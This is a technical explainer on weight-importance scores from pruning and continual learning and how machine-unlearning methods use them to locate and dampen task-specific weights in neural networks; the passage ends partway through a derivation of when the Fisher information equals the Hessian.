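# Weight-importance methods that find and dampen task-specific parameters

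## What it means to find and dampen the weights behind a task

Weight-importance methods edit a trained neural network so that it loses one skill, or one body of data, and keeps the rest. They score every weight by how much it matters to the unwanted material, then shrink or delete the weights that score high for that material and low for everything else. Engineers first used such scores to compress networks, by deleting the weights that mattered least, and to keep networks from losing old skills while learning new ones. Since 2020 researchers have also used them for machine unlearning, the removal of chosen data or knowledge from a trained model. The usual motives are privacy law, copyright and the removal of hazardous knowledge. Retraining without the unwanted data would also work, but it costs too much for a large model.

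### Weights, losses and transformers

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants called weights. The network multiplies its input by weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this in each layer. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

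A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its loss on a text, the measure of error used in training, is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training moves every weight a small step against its gradient, many thousands of times.

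Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that a pronoun's representation can include features of the name it refers to. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. One matrix of weights computes the activations of a few thousand hidden units, and a second matrix uses those activations to update the model's running representation of the text. The weights leading out of a hidden unit form its value vector, which many researchers treat as a unit of stored knowledge. Some methods score single weights, while others score whole hidden units.

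### The common recipe

The recipe needs two bodies of data, a forget set (what the model should lose) and a retain set (what it should keep). Let $I_{f,i}$ be the importance score of weight $i$ on the forget set and $I_{r,i}$ its score on the retain set. The edit then takes four steps:

1. Compute $I_{f,i}$ for every weight.
2. Compute $I_{r,i}$ for every weight.
3. Select the weights for which $I_{f,i} > \alpha I_{r,i}$, where the threshold $\alpha$ sets how lopsided a weight must be.
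4. Multiply each selected weight by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 is pruning, and anything above it is dampening.

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, develop this procedure by fixing two problems with a simpler one, which sets to zero every weight with any importance for the forget set. That would cause forgetting, but it would also wreck the network, because most weights have some importance for almost any data. Selecting weights by comparing the two scores solves this problem. However, setting the selected weights to zero would still treat a weight barely over the threshold the same as one a thousand times over it. Foster and colleagues therefore multiply each selected weight by $\min(\lambda I_{r,i}/I_{f,i},\, 1)$, where $\lambda$ is a second constant that the user sets, so that weights with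 more lopsided scores shrink more.

A hypothetical weight with a forget score of 0.50 and a retain score of 0.02 has a ratio of 25. With $\alpha = 10$ the rule selects it, and with $\lambda = 1$ it keeps 1/25, or 4%, of its value. No selected weight can keep more than $\lambda/\alpha$ of its value, here 10%, so dampening at these settings is close to pruning. It becomes properly gradual only when $\lambda$ is near $\alpha$.

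In practice, Foster and colleagues replace the retain score with a score over all the training data, which they can compute once and store before deleting the data. They justify this by noting that most forget sets are small. However, if the score is an average over examples and the forget set makes up a share $s$ of the data, the overall score is at least $s$ times the forget score, so the ratio of the forget score to the overall score can never exceed $1/s$. If a tenth of the data is to be forgotten, a threshold of 10 therefore selects no weights.

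Other versions remove a set fraction of the weights instead of using a threshold. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, prune language models by ranking the weights within each row of a matrix. A weight ranks higher the larger its magnitude and the more important it is to the forget set, and lower the more important it is to the retain set. They then set the top-ranked fraction to zero. They define "forget-critical" as a relative term because nearly every weight has some importance for both sets.

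That makes the retain set part of the definition, and a good one can be hard to find. In *TOFU*, an unlearning benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) suggest that text close in meaning to the forget set would make a good retain set, but warn that such text may not be available in real cases. If the forget set holds papers on dangerous viruses and the retain set holds general encyclopedia articles, comparing the two will pick out weights for biology or scientific prose, along with any weights specific to the dangerous material.

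### Unlearning by further training

The main alternative leaves the choice of weights to the optimizer. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) divide the field into gradient-based methods and methods that localize first and remove second. These names can be misleading because many importance scores also come from gradients. Localize-first methods use gradients to help choose the weights, whereas gradient-based unlearning uses them to update the weights through further training on a new objective. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) write that objective as a forget loss plus a constant times a retain loss. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the current model gives to the answer $y$ in the forget set, $\pi_0$ the probability before unlearning, and $|y|$ the length of $y$ in tokens.

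- Gradient ascent minimizes $\log \pi$, which is ordinary training in reverse, usually with no retain loss.
- Gradient difference runs training in reverse on the forget set and forwards on the retain set.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) minimizes $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+(\pi/\pi_0)^{\beta}\right)$, which pushes the answer's probability below its starting value but has a floor at zero; $\beta$ is a constant.
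- SimNPO puts $\pi^{1/|y|}$ in place of $\pi/\pi_0$, which removes the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.
- RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, pushes the activations on forget text towards a fixed random direction and penalizes any change in the activations on retain text.

Gradient ascent lacks the floor that NPO has. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent therefore keeps pushing at full strength on examples the model has already forgotten, until the model's output turns to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. The NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight, $2\pi^{\beta}/(\pi^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta})$, which starts at 1 and fades as the answer becomes unlikely. Fan and colleagues object that NPO behaves much like gradient ascent in its early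 steps because the weight starts at 1, and that measuring progress against the original model spends effort on examples that were easy to forget.

RMU is closer to the localizing methods than the others are. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes it as a controlled disturbance within a narrow window of feed-forward layers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), whose first version introduces a close forerunner of RMU, reports that it was enough to compute the loss at one layer and update that layer and the two before it. RMU restricts which layers it updates but does not score individual weights.

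### How researchers judge forgetting

Accuracy is the simplest measure. It should fall on the forget set and hold steady on the retain set. A method's retain-forget trade-off is how much retain-set accuracy it loses for a given drop in forget-set accuracy. *The WMDP Benchmark* provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, and forgetting can't be expected to lower accuracy much below that.

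For data removal, the standard for success is instead a model retrained without the forget set, which will still get some of that set right through general knowledge or luck. Fan and colleagues' results on a benchmark of news articles show why zero is the wrong goal. On questions about the articles to be forgotten, the original model scored 62.9 and the retrained model scored 33.3. Gradient ascent reduced that score to 0, but it also reduced the score on the retained articles to 0.

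Retraining a large model just to check an edit defeats the purpose, so Maini and colleagues designed TOFU to need only fine-tuning for the comparison. It consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all of them, uses an unlearning method to remove 1%, 5% or 10%, and fine-tunes a second model on the remainder for comparison. For each question in the forget set, a "truth ratio" compares the probability of several wrong answers with that of a rephrased right one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distributions of these ratios in the two models, and its p-value is the forget quality. A high value means that the test found no difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. A "model utility" score measures performance elsewhere. It is the harmonic mean of nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors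 and general facts, so one very bad result is enough to pull it down.

Membership inference tries to guess whether a given example was in a model's training data, using the fact that a model usually has lower loss on examples it trained on. The simplest attack, as defined in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), uses only the average loss per token. After perfect unlearning, the attacker should do no better than chance. Excessive unlearning also leaves traces. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) gave gradient difference a privacy score of 0.003, against 1.00 for the retrained model, because it had forgotten too aggressively and no longer behaved like a model that had never seen the data.

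Extraction strength measures how much of an answer a model needs as a hint before it completes the rest word for word. If the answer has $T$ tokens and the model needs the first $k$ of them, the extraction strength is $1 - k/T$. A model that reproduces a ten-token answer after seeing three tokens scores 0.7. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) explains that a model scores 1 if it gives the whole answer from the question alone, and 0 if no partial hint is enough for it to complete the rest. Because the measure requires exact wording, a model that gets every token right except the last scores 0, even though it may well know the fact.

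*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) holds that a good measure should reflect how much knowledge remains in the parameters, regardless of what the model outputs. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve measures on this. They trained 30 models with the target facts and 30 without, and checked how well each measure told the two groups apart. They also checked whether each measure's results for unlearned models stayed stable after rounding the weights to four bits and a little further training. Extraction strength did best overall. Membership inference separated the groups about as well, but its results often changed after rounding, even though rounding adds no knowledge to the model.

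A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether the lost material comes back. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports recovering at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining, for every tested method that had preserved the model's other abilities well. The result depends heavily on the data used for the further training. Chen and colleagues use retain data, forget data or a mixture. Training on forget data will teach the facts to any model, including one that never knew them, so the useful measure is how quickly the model recovers them. Dorna and colleagues compare the recovery with that of a retrained model given the same further training. If the material does not come back, the result is harder to interpret, because a stronger attack might have recovered it.

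### Four claims about a weight

When a method flags a set of weights as the ones behind a model's knowledge of virology, that claim can have any of four meanings, and papers often switch between them.

*Sensitivity* means that nudging the weight changes the model's loss or output on virology text. Most importance scores estimate this effect for small changes around the weight's current value, but deleting a weight is usually a large change.

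A weight is *necessary* if the model can no longer answer virology questions without it. A sensitive weight may not be necessary, since the rest of the network may compensate for its loss. A weight can also play a role in the task even if deleting it does no harm, because two weights can back each other up, and the model then fails only when both are removed. Necessity is therefore often a property of sets of weights.

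A weight is *selective* if it matters for virology and little for anything else. A weight that helps the model form grammatical sentences is not selective, because it is necessary for all answers, including those about virology. A claim of selectivity always depends on which other abilities researchers measured.

*Storage* means that the weight holds the knowledge itself. A weight could pass all the earlier tests and fail this one if it only routes virology questions to the part of the network that holds the facts. Deleting it would ruin the answers on virology and leave other subjects alone, but the facts would remain, and a little further training could build a new route to them. Boglioni and colleagues draw the same distinction between erasing knowledge and obfuscating it.

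Each kind of evidence in the literature reaches some of these claims and misses others.

| Evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical analysis of the scores | Sensitivity: when a score tracks the true effect of changing a weight | Whether trained networks meet the assumptions |
| Comparison with a retrained model | Whether the whole edit gives the behavior of a model that never saw the data | Which weights did the work, and what remains inside |
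| Ablation (deleting weights and measuring the damage) | Necessity, and selectivity if the experimenter also measures other tasks | Whether a different set of weights would have served as well |
| Random choice of weights as a control | Whether the score selects better than chance | Storage |
| Planted knowledge | Storage, against a known location | Whether knowledge from ordinary training settles in the same way |
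| Further training after the edit | Storage, mainly by counting against it when knowledge returns quickly | Whether knowledge that stays away is gone or only harder to reach |

Comparisons with gradient-based unlearning test whether localizing the weights first gives a better edit. They provide only indirect evidence about the four claims, because an edit can suppress an answer without changing the weights that store it.

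Storage is the hardest of the four to test, because nobody knows in advance where an ordinary model keeps a fact. Boglioni and colleagues point out that grading one attribution method against another would show only whether the two agree. They instead choose where the facts will be stored before the model learns them. They take the personal details of 1,200 fictitious people from an existing synthetic dataset, split the people into six groups, and assign each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. While the model trains on one group's details, only that group's weights may change. They can then grade an unlearning method on whether it edits the right weights. This setup is somewhat less realistic than ordinary training, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in an ordinary model may not be very localized.

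## How importance scores are calculated, from pruning to continual learning

The direct way to measure a weight's importance is to change it and run the data through the network again, but a model with a billion weights would need a billion such runs. Estimates that need less computation came first from pruning and then from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn one task after another. Unlearning methods use ideas from both fields.

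### Scores for deleting weights

Calculus gives an estimate of the damage without any trial deletions. Let $L$ be the loss and let each weight $w_i$ change by a small amount $\delta_i$. The Taylor expansion of the loss is

$$\Delta L = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_i H_{ii}\,\delta_i^2 \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j \;+\; \text{higher-order terms.}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to weight $i$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The entry $H_{ii}$ is the curvature for weight $i$, or how sharply the loss bends as that weight changes. For two different weights, $H_{ij}$ measures how much changing weight $j$ alters the effect of changing weight $i$.

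In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla keep only the second term. They drop the first because the gradient is zero once training has reached a minimum, the third by assuming that weights do not interact, and the rest by assuming that the loss is close to quadratic. Deleting a weight means setting $\delta_i = -w_i$, so the estimated damage, which they call the weight's saliency, is

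$$s_i = \tfrac12 H_{ii}\,w_i^2 .$$

A large weight can therefore be safer to remove than a small one if the loss is much flatter in its direction. Calculating all the $H_{ii}$ takes about as much work as calculating the gradient.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a 2,578-parameter network for reading handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the training error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph. The sum of the saliencies matched the true rise in error for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the weights, and then fell below it, partly because interactions between weights, which the score ignores, began to matter. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the weights and keep almost the same performance. They also mention shrinking the low-saliency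 weights instead of deleting them, which dampens the least important weights rather than the most important ones.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, object to the assumption that weights do not interact. Every Hessian they examined had large entries off the diagonal. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps these entries and asks how much damage would remain if the other weights shifted to make up for the deletion as well as they could. For weight $q$ the answer is

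$$s_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}, \qquad \delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q ,$$

where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian and $e_q$ is a vector with a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. The second formula gives the compensating changes, which the method applies at once, without retraining.

Hassibi and Stork's clearest test used a nine-weight network trained on XOR, the rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage score, left the network unable to learn the rule even with more training. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and kept the error at zero. When they repeated the test from other starting points, the two older methods sometimes deleted the correct weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon always did. On three small logic benchmarks, it needed 14, 15 and 4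 weights to match the accuracy of networks with 58, 39 and 39. In a network that converts text to speech sounds, it cut the number of weights from 5,546 to 1,560, with some retraining along the way, and the test error fell.

Optimal Brain Damage estimates the harm from removing a weight while the rest of the network stays fixed, whereas Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates the harm after the remaining weights have adapted. A weight can score high on the first measure and low on the second because another weight could compensate for its removal. This matters for unlearning because further training after an edit lets the remaining weights adapt in the same way.

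Unlearning methods nevertheless rarely use the full Hessian, because it has a row and a column for every weight. A network of 2,600 weights gives nearly 7 million entries, and a billion weights would give $10^{18}$. *Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Hassibi, Stork and Wolff, 1993) reduced the storage by keeping only the Hessian's dominant directions. SparseGPT, a more recent method for language models, works with the inverse Hessian of one layer at a time. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes it as accurate but still computationally demanding.

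#### SNIP

The method called SNIP keeps the first term of the expansion, which Le Cun and colleagues dropped. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, wanted to prune a network once, before training it, when the gradient is far from zero. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) sets out the derivation. Multiply every weight $w_i$ by a switch $c_i$, where 1 leaves the weight in place and 0 deletes it. The score is the size of the loss's slope with respect to the switch while all the switches are at 1. By the chain rule,

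$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i}\right| = \left|w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right| .$$

This score is the absolute value of the gradient times the weight, a first-order Taylor estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were deleted. Lee and colleagues used it to prune networks for three image-classification datasets. After ordinary training, the very sparse networks were virtually as accurate as the full ones.

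On a fully trained network, the score is not very informative when computed over all the training data, because the average gradient is near zero. It can still be informative on a forget set alone, because one part of the data can have a sizeable gradient that the gradients of the other parts cancel. Taking the absolute value discards useful information about whether deleting a weight would raise or lower the loss. When the weight and its gradient have the same sign, the first-order estimate is that deleting the weight would lower the loss.

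#### Wanda

Wanda, short for pruning by weights and activations, needs no gradients at all. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced it for models so large that even one round of retraining is a burden. For the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ of a layer, the score is

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\cdot\lVert x_j\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\lVert x_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of that input's activations over a small sample of text. The method compares weights only with others that feed the same output and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. It needs only forward passes over the sample. Certain activations in large language models are consistently much larger than the rest, as *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) explains, so a small weight attached to one of them can matter more than a big weight attached to a quiet one. According to the same paper,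 Wanda does much better than pruning by size alone and about as well as SparseGPT.

Wanda is also closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. Suppose the damage from deleting a weight is half the squared change in the layer's output, averaged over $n$ tokens. The curvature for $w_{ij}$ is then the average of $x_j^2$, and the Optimal Brain Damage score is $S_{ij}^2/(2n)$, which ranks the weights in the same order as Wanda. Measuring damage at the layer's output ignores what later layers do with it. Wanda would therefore give a high score to a weight that carries a strong signal, even if that signal has no effect on the final answer. *Wanda++* (2025) cites evidence that gradients still help when combined with the Wanda score, and adds gradients calculated over a limited region of the network.

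### Scores for protecting weights

A network that learns task A and then trains only on task B often loses the ability to do task A, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to discourage changes to the weights that are important for A during training on B, while letting the other weights change freely.

#### Elastic Weight Consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derive this remedy from probability theory. After training on A, some settings of the weights are more plausible than others given A's data, and this distribution contains all that the network has learned about A. The exact distribution is too complicated to calculate, so they replace it with a bell curve for each weight, centered on the trained value $w_{A,i}$. The narrower the curve, the more task A depends on that weight. They set the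 narrowness with the diagonal Fisher information,

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y|x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^{2}\right],$$

where $x$ is an input from task A and $y$ is a label drawn from the network's own predictions. Squaring each gradient before averaging prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling, so the score can be large even when the average gradient is zero. Training on B then minimizes

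$$L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_{A,i})^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. Near a minimum, and under conditions that trained networks meet only roughly, $F_i$ equals the curvature $H_{ii}$. The penalty is then the same estimate of damage as in Optimal Brain Damage, applied to the change that training makes instead of to a deletion.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues made a series of tasks from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the first task better, but the network could not learn the second one properly. When the Fisher scores set the strength of each weight's penalty, the network learned the new tasks and kept the old ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic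 forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the comparison on shuffled and rotated digits and again found much less forgetting, but slightly slower learning on new tasks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, with a maximum total score of 10 for playing every game at human level. The total stayed below 1 without the penalty. Adding the penalty allowed the network to learn several games, though it did less well than ten separate networks.

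They suspected that the scores were partly to blame, so they added random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher scores did less harm than noise spread evenly, which supports the ranking. But noise limited to changes that should have had no effect according to the Fisher information did about as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-scoring weights. Some weights that looked irrelevant were therefore important.

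They then compared the Fisher scores of pairs of tasks to measure how much the tasks shared weights. Very different tasks had little overlap in the early layers but shared many weights near the output, probably because both had the same ten labels. Even tasks that look unrelated can therefore depend on the same weights, which limits how selective any edit can be.

#### Synaptic Intelligence

The Fisher score describes the network at the end of training. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, instead add up each weight's contribution over the whole course of training. Whenever a weight moves a short distance, the loss changes by about the gradient times that distance. The total for weight $i$ is a path integral,

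$$\omega_i = -\int g_i(t)\,\frac{dw_i}{dt}\,dt ,$$

with the minus sign so that a fall in the loss counts as a positive contribution. Summed over all the weights, these contributions equal the total fall in the loss. The final score divides by the square of the distance between the weight's first and last values:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{(\Delta w_i)^2+\xi}.$$

The constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. Dividing by the squared distance a weight moved turns the drop in loss into a measure of curvature. If the loss were a separate quadratic bowl for each weight, a weight that moved a distance $\Delta w_i$ to the bottom would lower the loss by $\tfrac12H_{ii}(\Delta w_i)^2$, and the score would be half the curvature. In real networks the curvature changes during training, so Zenke and colleagues do not expect the score to match this value exactly.

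They split MNIST into five tasks of two digits each. After ordinary training on all five, accuracy on the first two tasks fell to chance, whereas penalties based on the new score kept it close to its original level. On ten shuffled-pixel tasks, the method did about as well as Elastic Weight Consolidation. It also needs no separate pass over the data when a task ends, because it collects the scores during training. However, the path integral can't be computed for a finished model without a record of its training. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) add in *Memory Aware Synapses* that a pretrained weight may be important to a new task without having to move much, and so get too low a score.

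#### Memory Aware Synapses

Aljundi and colleagues base their own score on the network's output $f(x)$ instead of its loss. This lets them score a finished model on any inputs, with or without correct answers. For a single output, the score is the average size of the output's gradient:

$$\Omega_i = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial f(x_k)}{\partial w_i}\right| .$$

A network with many outputs would need a separate gradient calculation for each one. Using the gradient of the squared length of the output vector reduces this to a single calculation. In a test on pairs of image tasks, this shortcut made no measurable difference to forgetting.

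With these scores, an image network trained on eight tasks in turn, including flowers, birds, cars and house numbers, had average forgetting of 0.49%, lower than with either Elastic Weight Consolidation or Synaptic Intelligence. In a second experiment, more relevant to unlearning, the scores were calculated from a single species of flower before the network was trained on the remaining tasks. Accuracy on that species fell by 2%, compared with 8% on the flower dataset as a whole, and the later tasks did better because more weights were free to change. The scores were therefore partly specific to that species, even though other flowers must share many of its features. Unlearning needs a similar difference in scores between the forget set and the rest of the data.

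#### How different the three scores are

*Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) shows that Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses both come close to the square root of the Fisher information in practice. So although these three scores come from separate lines of reasoning, their agreement on a set of weights may not be independent confirmation that those weights are important.

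Synaptic Intelligence is related to the Fisher information because of a bias in how programs calculate it. Training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, which gives the true gradient $g$ plus noise $\sigma$. The path integral is defined as the sum of the true gradient times each step, but the usual program uses the same noisy gradient for both. With plain gradient descent, this gives $(g+\sigma)^2$ and adds an average error of $\sigma^2$. Benzing found that this error was five to six times larger than the quantity the score was meant to measure. The usual optimizer, Adam, also divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. That average approximates the Fisher information, so dividing the squared gradient by the square root of the average leaves roughly the square root of the Fisher information.

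Benzing tested the explanation by separating the two parts of the score. If the path integral made the score effective, the error alone should be useless. With the full score, average accuracy was 97.2% on shuffled digits and 74.4% on a sequence of color-image tasks. Using only the error gave 97.2% and 75.1%, while removing the error lowered the results to 96.3% and 72.5%. If the explanation is right, larger batches should also harm the method because they contain less noise. With larger batches, accuracy on the color images fell to 70.0%, while a score built directly from the running average stayed at 74.4%.

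The argument for Memory Aware Synapses is that a confident classifier puts nearly all its probability on one label, so the gradient of the squared output is nearly proportional to the gradient of that label's log-probability. When the gradients are mostly noise, the average size of this gradient is approximately proportional to the square root of its average square. The correlation between the two scores was around 0.9 on shuffled digits and close to 1 on the color images.

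These experiments used small image networks, and the match for Synaptic Intelligence weakened when the penalty for changing weights was strong. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat agreement among the three methods as independent evidence. Replacing one of these scores with another in an unlearning method may leave the method nearly unchanged.

### Integrated gradients, a score for neurons

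Some methods score neurons, or hidden units, by how much each one's activation contributes to an answer. The gradient alone can be a misleading measure of this contribution. For example, if an output rises in proportion to a unit's activation up to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at an activation of 2 is zero, even though the output would fall to zero without that unit.

Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual activation. With a baseline of zero for every unit, the score for unit $j$ is

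$$\mathrm{IG}_j = a_j\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(s\,a)}{\partial a_j}\,ds ,$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, and $F$ is the output of interest, often the probability of the correct answer. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is $2\times\tfrac12 = 1$, the unit's whole contribution. The scores of all the units add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. In practice, a program approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at perhaps 20 points along the path.

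Like Synaptic Intelligence, this method computes a path integral, but its path runs through the activations of a trained model, so it needs no record of training. It scores a unit on one input at a time. A unit that scores high on one input may also matter for others, so a method that edits neurons has to compare scores across many inputs.

### All the scores on one small model

A model with three weights and no hidden layer is enough to compare the scores. Its output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$, and its loss is half the squared error. It has four training examples, with inputs (3, 6, 1), (3, 6, −1), (1, −2, 1) and (1, −2, −1) and targets 26, 16, 4 and −6. Training finds the weights 3, 2 and 5, which fit all four exactly. The curvatures, which are the averages of the squared inputs, are 5, 20 and 1. The first two inputs tend to rise and fall together, so their weights interact, with $H_{12}=8$.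 The third weight does not interact with either.

| Score | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 22.5 | 40 | 12.5 |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | 8.1 | 14.4 | 12.5 |
| SNIP, before training, with all weights at 1 | 18 | 36 | 4 |
| Wanda | 13.4 | 17.9 | 10 |
| Diagonal Fisher information | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| Synaptic Intelligence, trained from weights of 1 | 2.34 | 26.64 | 0.5 |
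| Memory Aware Synapses, single-output version | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, for the inputs of example 1 | 9 | 12 | 5 |

The Fisher row is calculated as if the model predicted each target with random error of variance 1. The Synaptic Intelligence row is calculated for tiny training steps on all four examples at once, so it doesn't have the bias that Benzing found. The last row gives scores for the three inputs, as if they were hidden units, and these scores add up to the model's output of 26.

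The three oldest pruning methods each delete a different weight. Pruning by size deletes weight 2, which raises the average loss by 40, the worst possible choice. Optimal Brain Damage deletes weight 3, which raises it by 12.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes weight 1, which would raise the loss by 22.5 if nothing else changed, but it also increases weight 2 from 2 to 3.2, so the loss rises by only 8.1. Interactions between weights also make it harder to predict the effect of deleting several at once. Adding the Optimal Brain Damage scores for weights 1 and 2 predicts a rise of 62.5 if both are deleted, but the actual rise is 110.5.

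The SNIP scores would all be zero after training, because the model fits every example and has no gradient left. Among the continual-learning scores, Memory Aware Synapses gives 2, 4 and 1, close to the square roots of the Fisher values, 2.24, 4.47 and 1. Synaptic Intelligence gives weight 3 exactly half its curvature, because that weight doesn't interact with the others. It gives weight 2 far more than half its curvature, because that weight climbs to about 2.4 during training and then falls back to 2. The method counts the loss reduction from the whole climb but divides by only the net distance the weight moved.

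### From protecting weights to weakening them

Continual learning protects the weights that score high for a task, and unlearning weakens them. *ConceptPrune* (2024) similarly reverses Wanda by deleting the highest-scoring weights in an image generator instead of the lowest. Mistakes have different consequences after these reversals, even though the scores are calculated the same way.

If a score wrongly marks a weight as important to the old task, a continual-learning method holds that weight near its old value. This does no harm to anything the network can already do. It leaves new tasks with one fewer weight to use, but a large network usually has plenty of others. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on this surplus when they argue that a solution for a new task probably lies close to the solution for the old one. An unlearning method that makes the same mistake shrinks a weight that the retained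 abilities may need, which can degrade them immediately.

In the small model, let the first two examples be the forget set and the last two the retain set. The Fisher scores of the three weights are 9, 36 and 1 on the forget set and 1, 4 and 1 on the retain set, so weights 1 and 2 are nine times as important to the forget set as to the retain set, and weight 3 is equally important to both. Deleting weights 1 and 2 raises the average loss from 0 to 220.5 on the forget set but only from 0 to 0.5 on the retain set. Also deleting weight 3 raises the forget-set loss only slightly, to 233, but raises the retain-set loss to 13. If the aim had been to protect the first two examples, protecting weight 3 as well would not have harmed them.

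In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) repeat their earlier dampening procedure on an image classifier, using the Memory Aware Synapses score and varying the threshold $\alpha$. Before dampening, the classifier had 76.27% accuracy on the retained classes and 80.90% on pictures of rockets, the class to be forgotten.

| Threshold $\alpha$ | Accuracy on retained classes | Accuracy on rockets |
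|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.87% | 0% |
| 5 | 74.72% | 0% |
| 10 | 75.67% | 0% |
| 25 | 76.10% | 0% |
| 50 | 76.32% | 71.88% |

At a threshold of 1, the method dampened too many weights and ruined the classifier. At 50, it missed most of the weights that mattered for recognizing rockets and left the model almost unchanged. A fairly wide range of thresholds in between worked.

The equal penalty that Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried amounts to marking every weight as important, and it stopped the network from learning the second task. If a score instead misses an important weight, new training can overwrite that weight. In dampening, a missed weight makes forgetting incomplete but doesn't harm other abilities. Success in continual learning is therefore only weak evidence that a score suits unlearning, because those experiments mainly test whether a score misses important weights, while unlearning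 needs a score that rarely marks weights the retained abilities depend on.

To avoid marking too many weights, researchers usually compare each weight's score on the forget data with its score on the retain data. The pruning scores include the weight's size, which is the same for both datasets, so dividing one score by the other cancels it out. With Wanda, only the ratio of the input activations remains, and every weight leaving the same hidden unit gets the same ratio, whether the weight is large or negligible. This is why Chen and colleagues multiply the ratio by the weight's size and then add a further term for size to their ranking.

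How strict a threshold is also depends on the score. In the small model, weights 1 and 2 have a forget-to-retain ratio of 9 by Fisher information but only 3 by Wanda or Memory Aware Synapses, which do not square their inputs. A threshold of 5 therefore selects both weights under Fisher information and neither under the other two scores. If Benzing's square-root relation holds in larger networks, a threshold of 10 on the Memory Aware Synapses score is about as strict as a threshold of 100 on the Fisher information. Two methods with the same threshold may therefore edit very different numbers of weights, so a difference in their results does not necessarily mean that one score locates knowledge better.

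## Theory: what an importance score can and cannot show

Many dampening methods score weights by the diagonal Fisher information because it approximates the curvature of the loss. Foster and colleagues call the two equivalent, assuming that training has minimized the loss. Under that assumption, a high score on the forget set means that the loss on that data curves sharply as the weight changes. This doesn't show that the weight holds the knowledge. The score describes the effect of a small change to one weight, but an edit makes large changes to many. A model may also need a weight to produce an answer that is stored elsewhere.

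### When the Fisher information equals the Hessian

For one example with label $y$, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to $y$. The curvature of the loss for weight $w$ is

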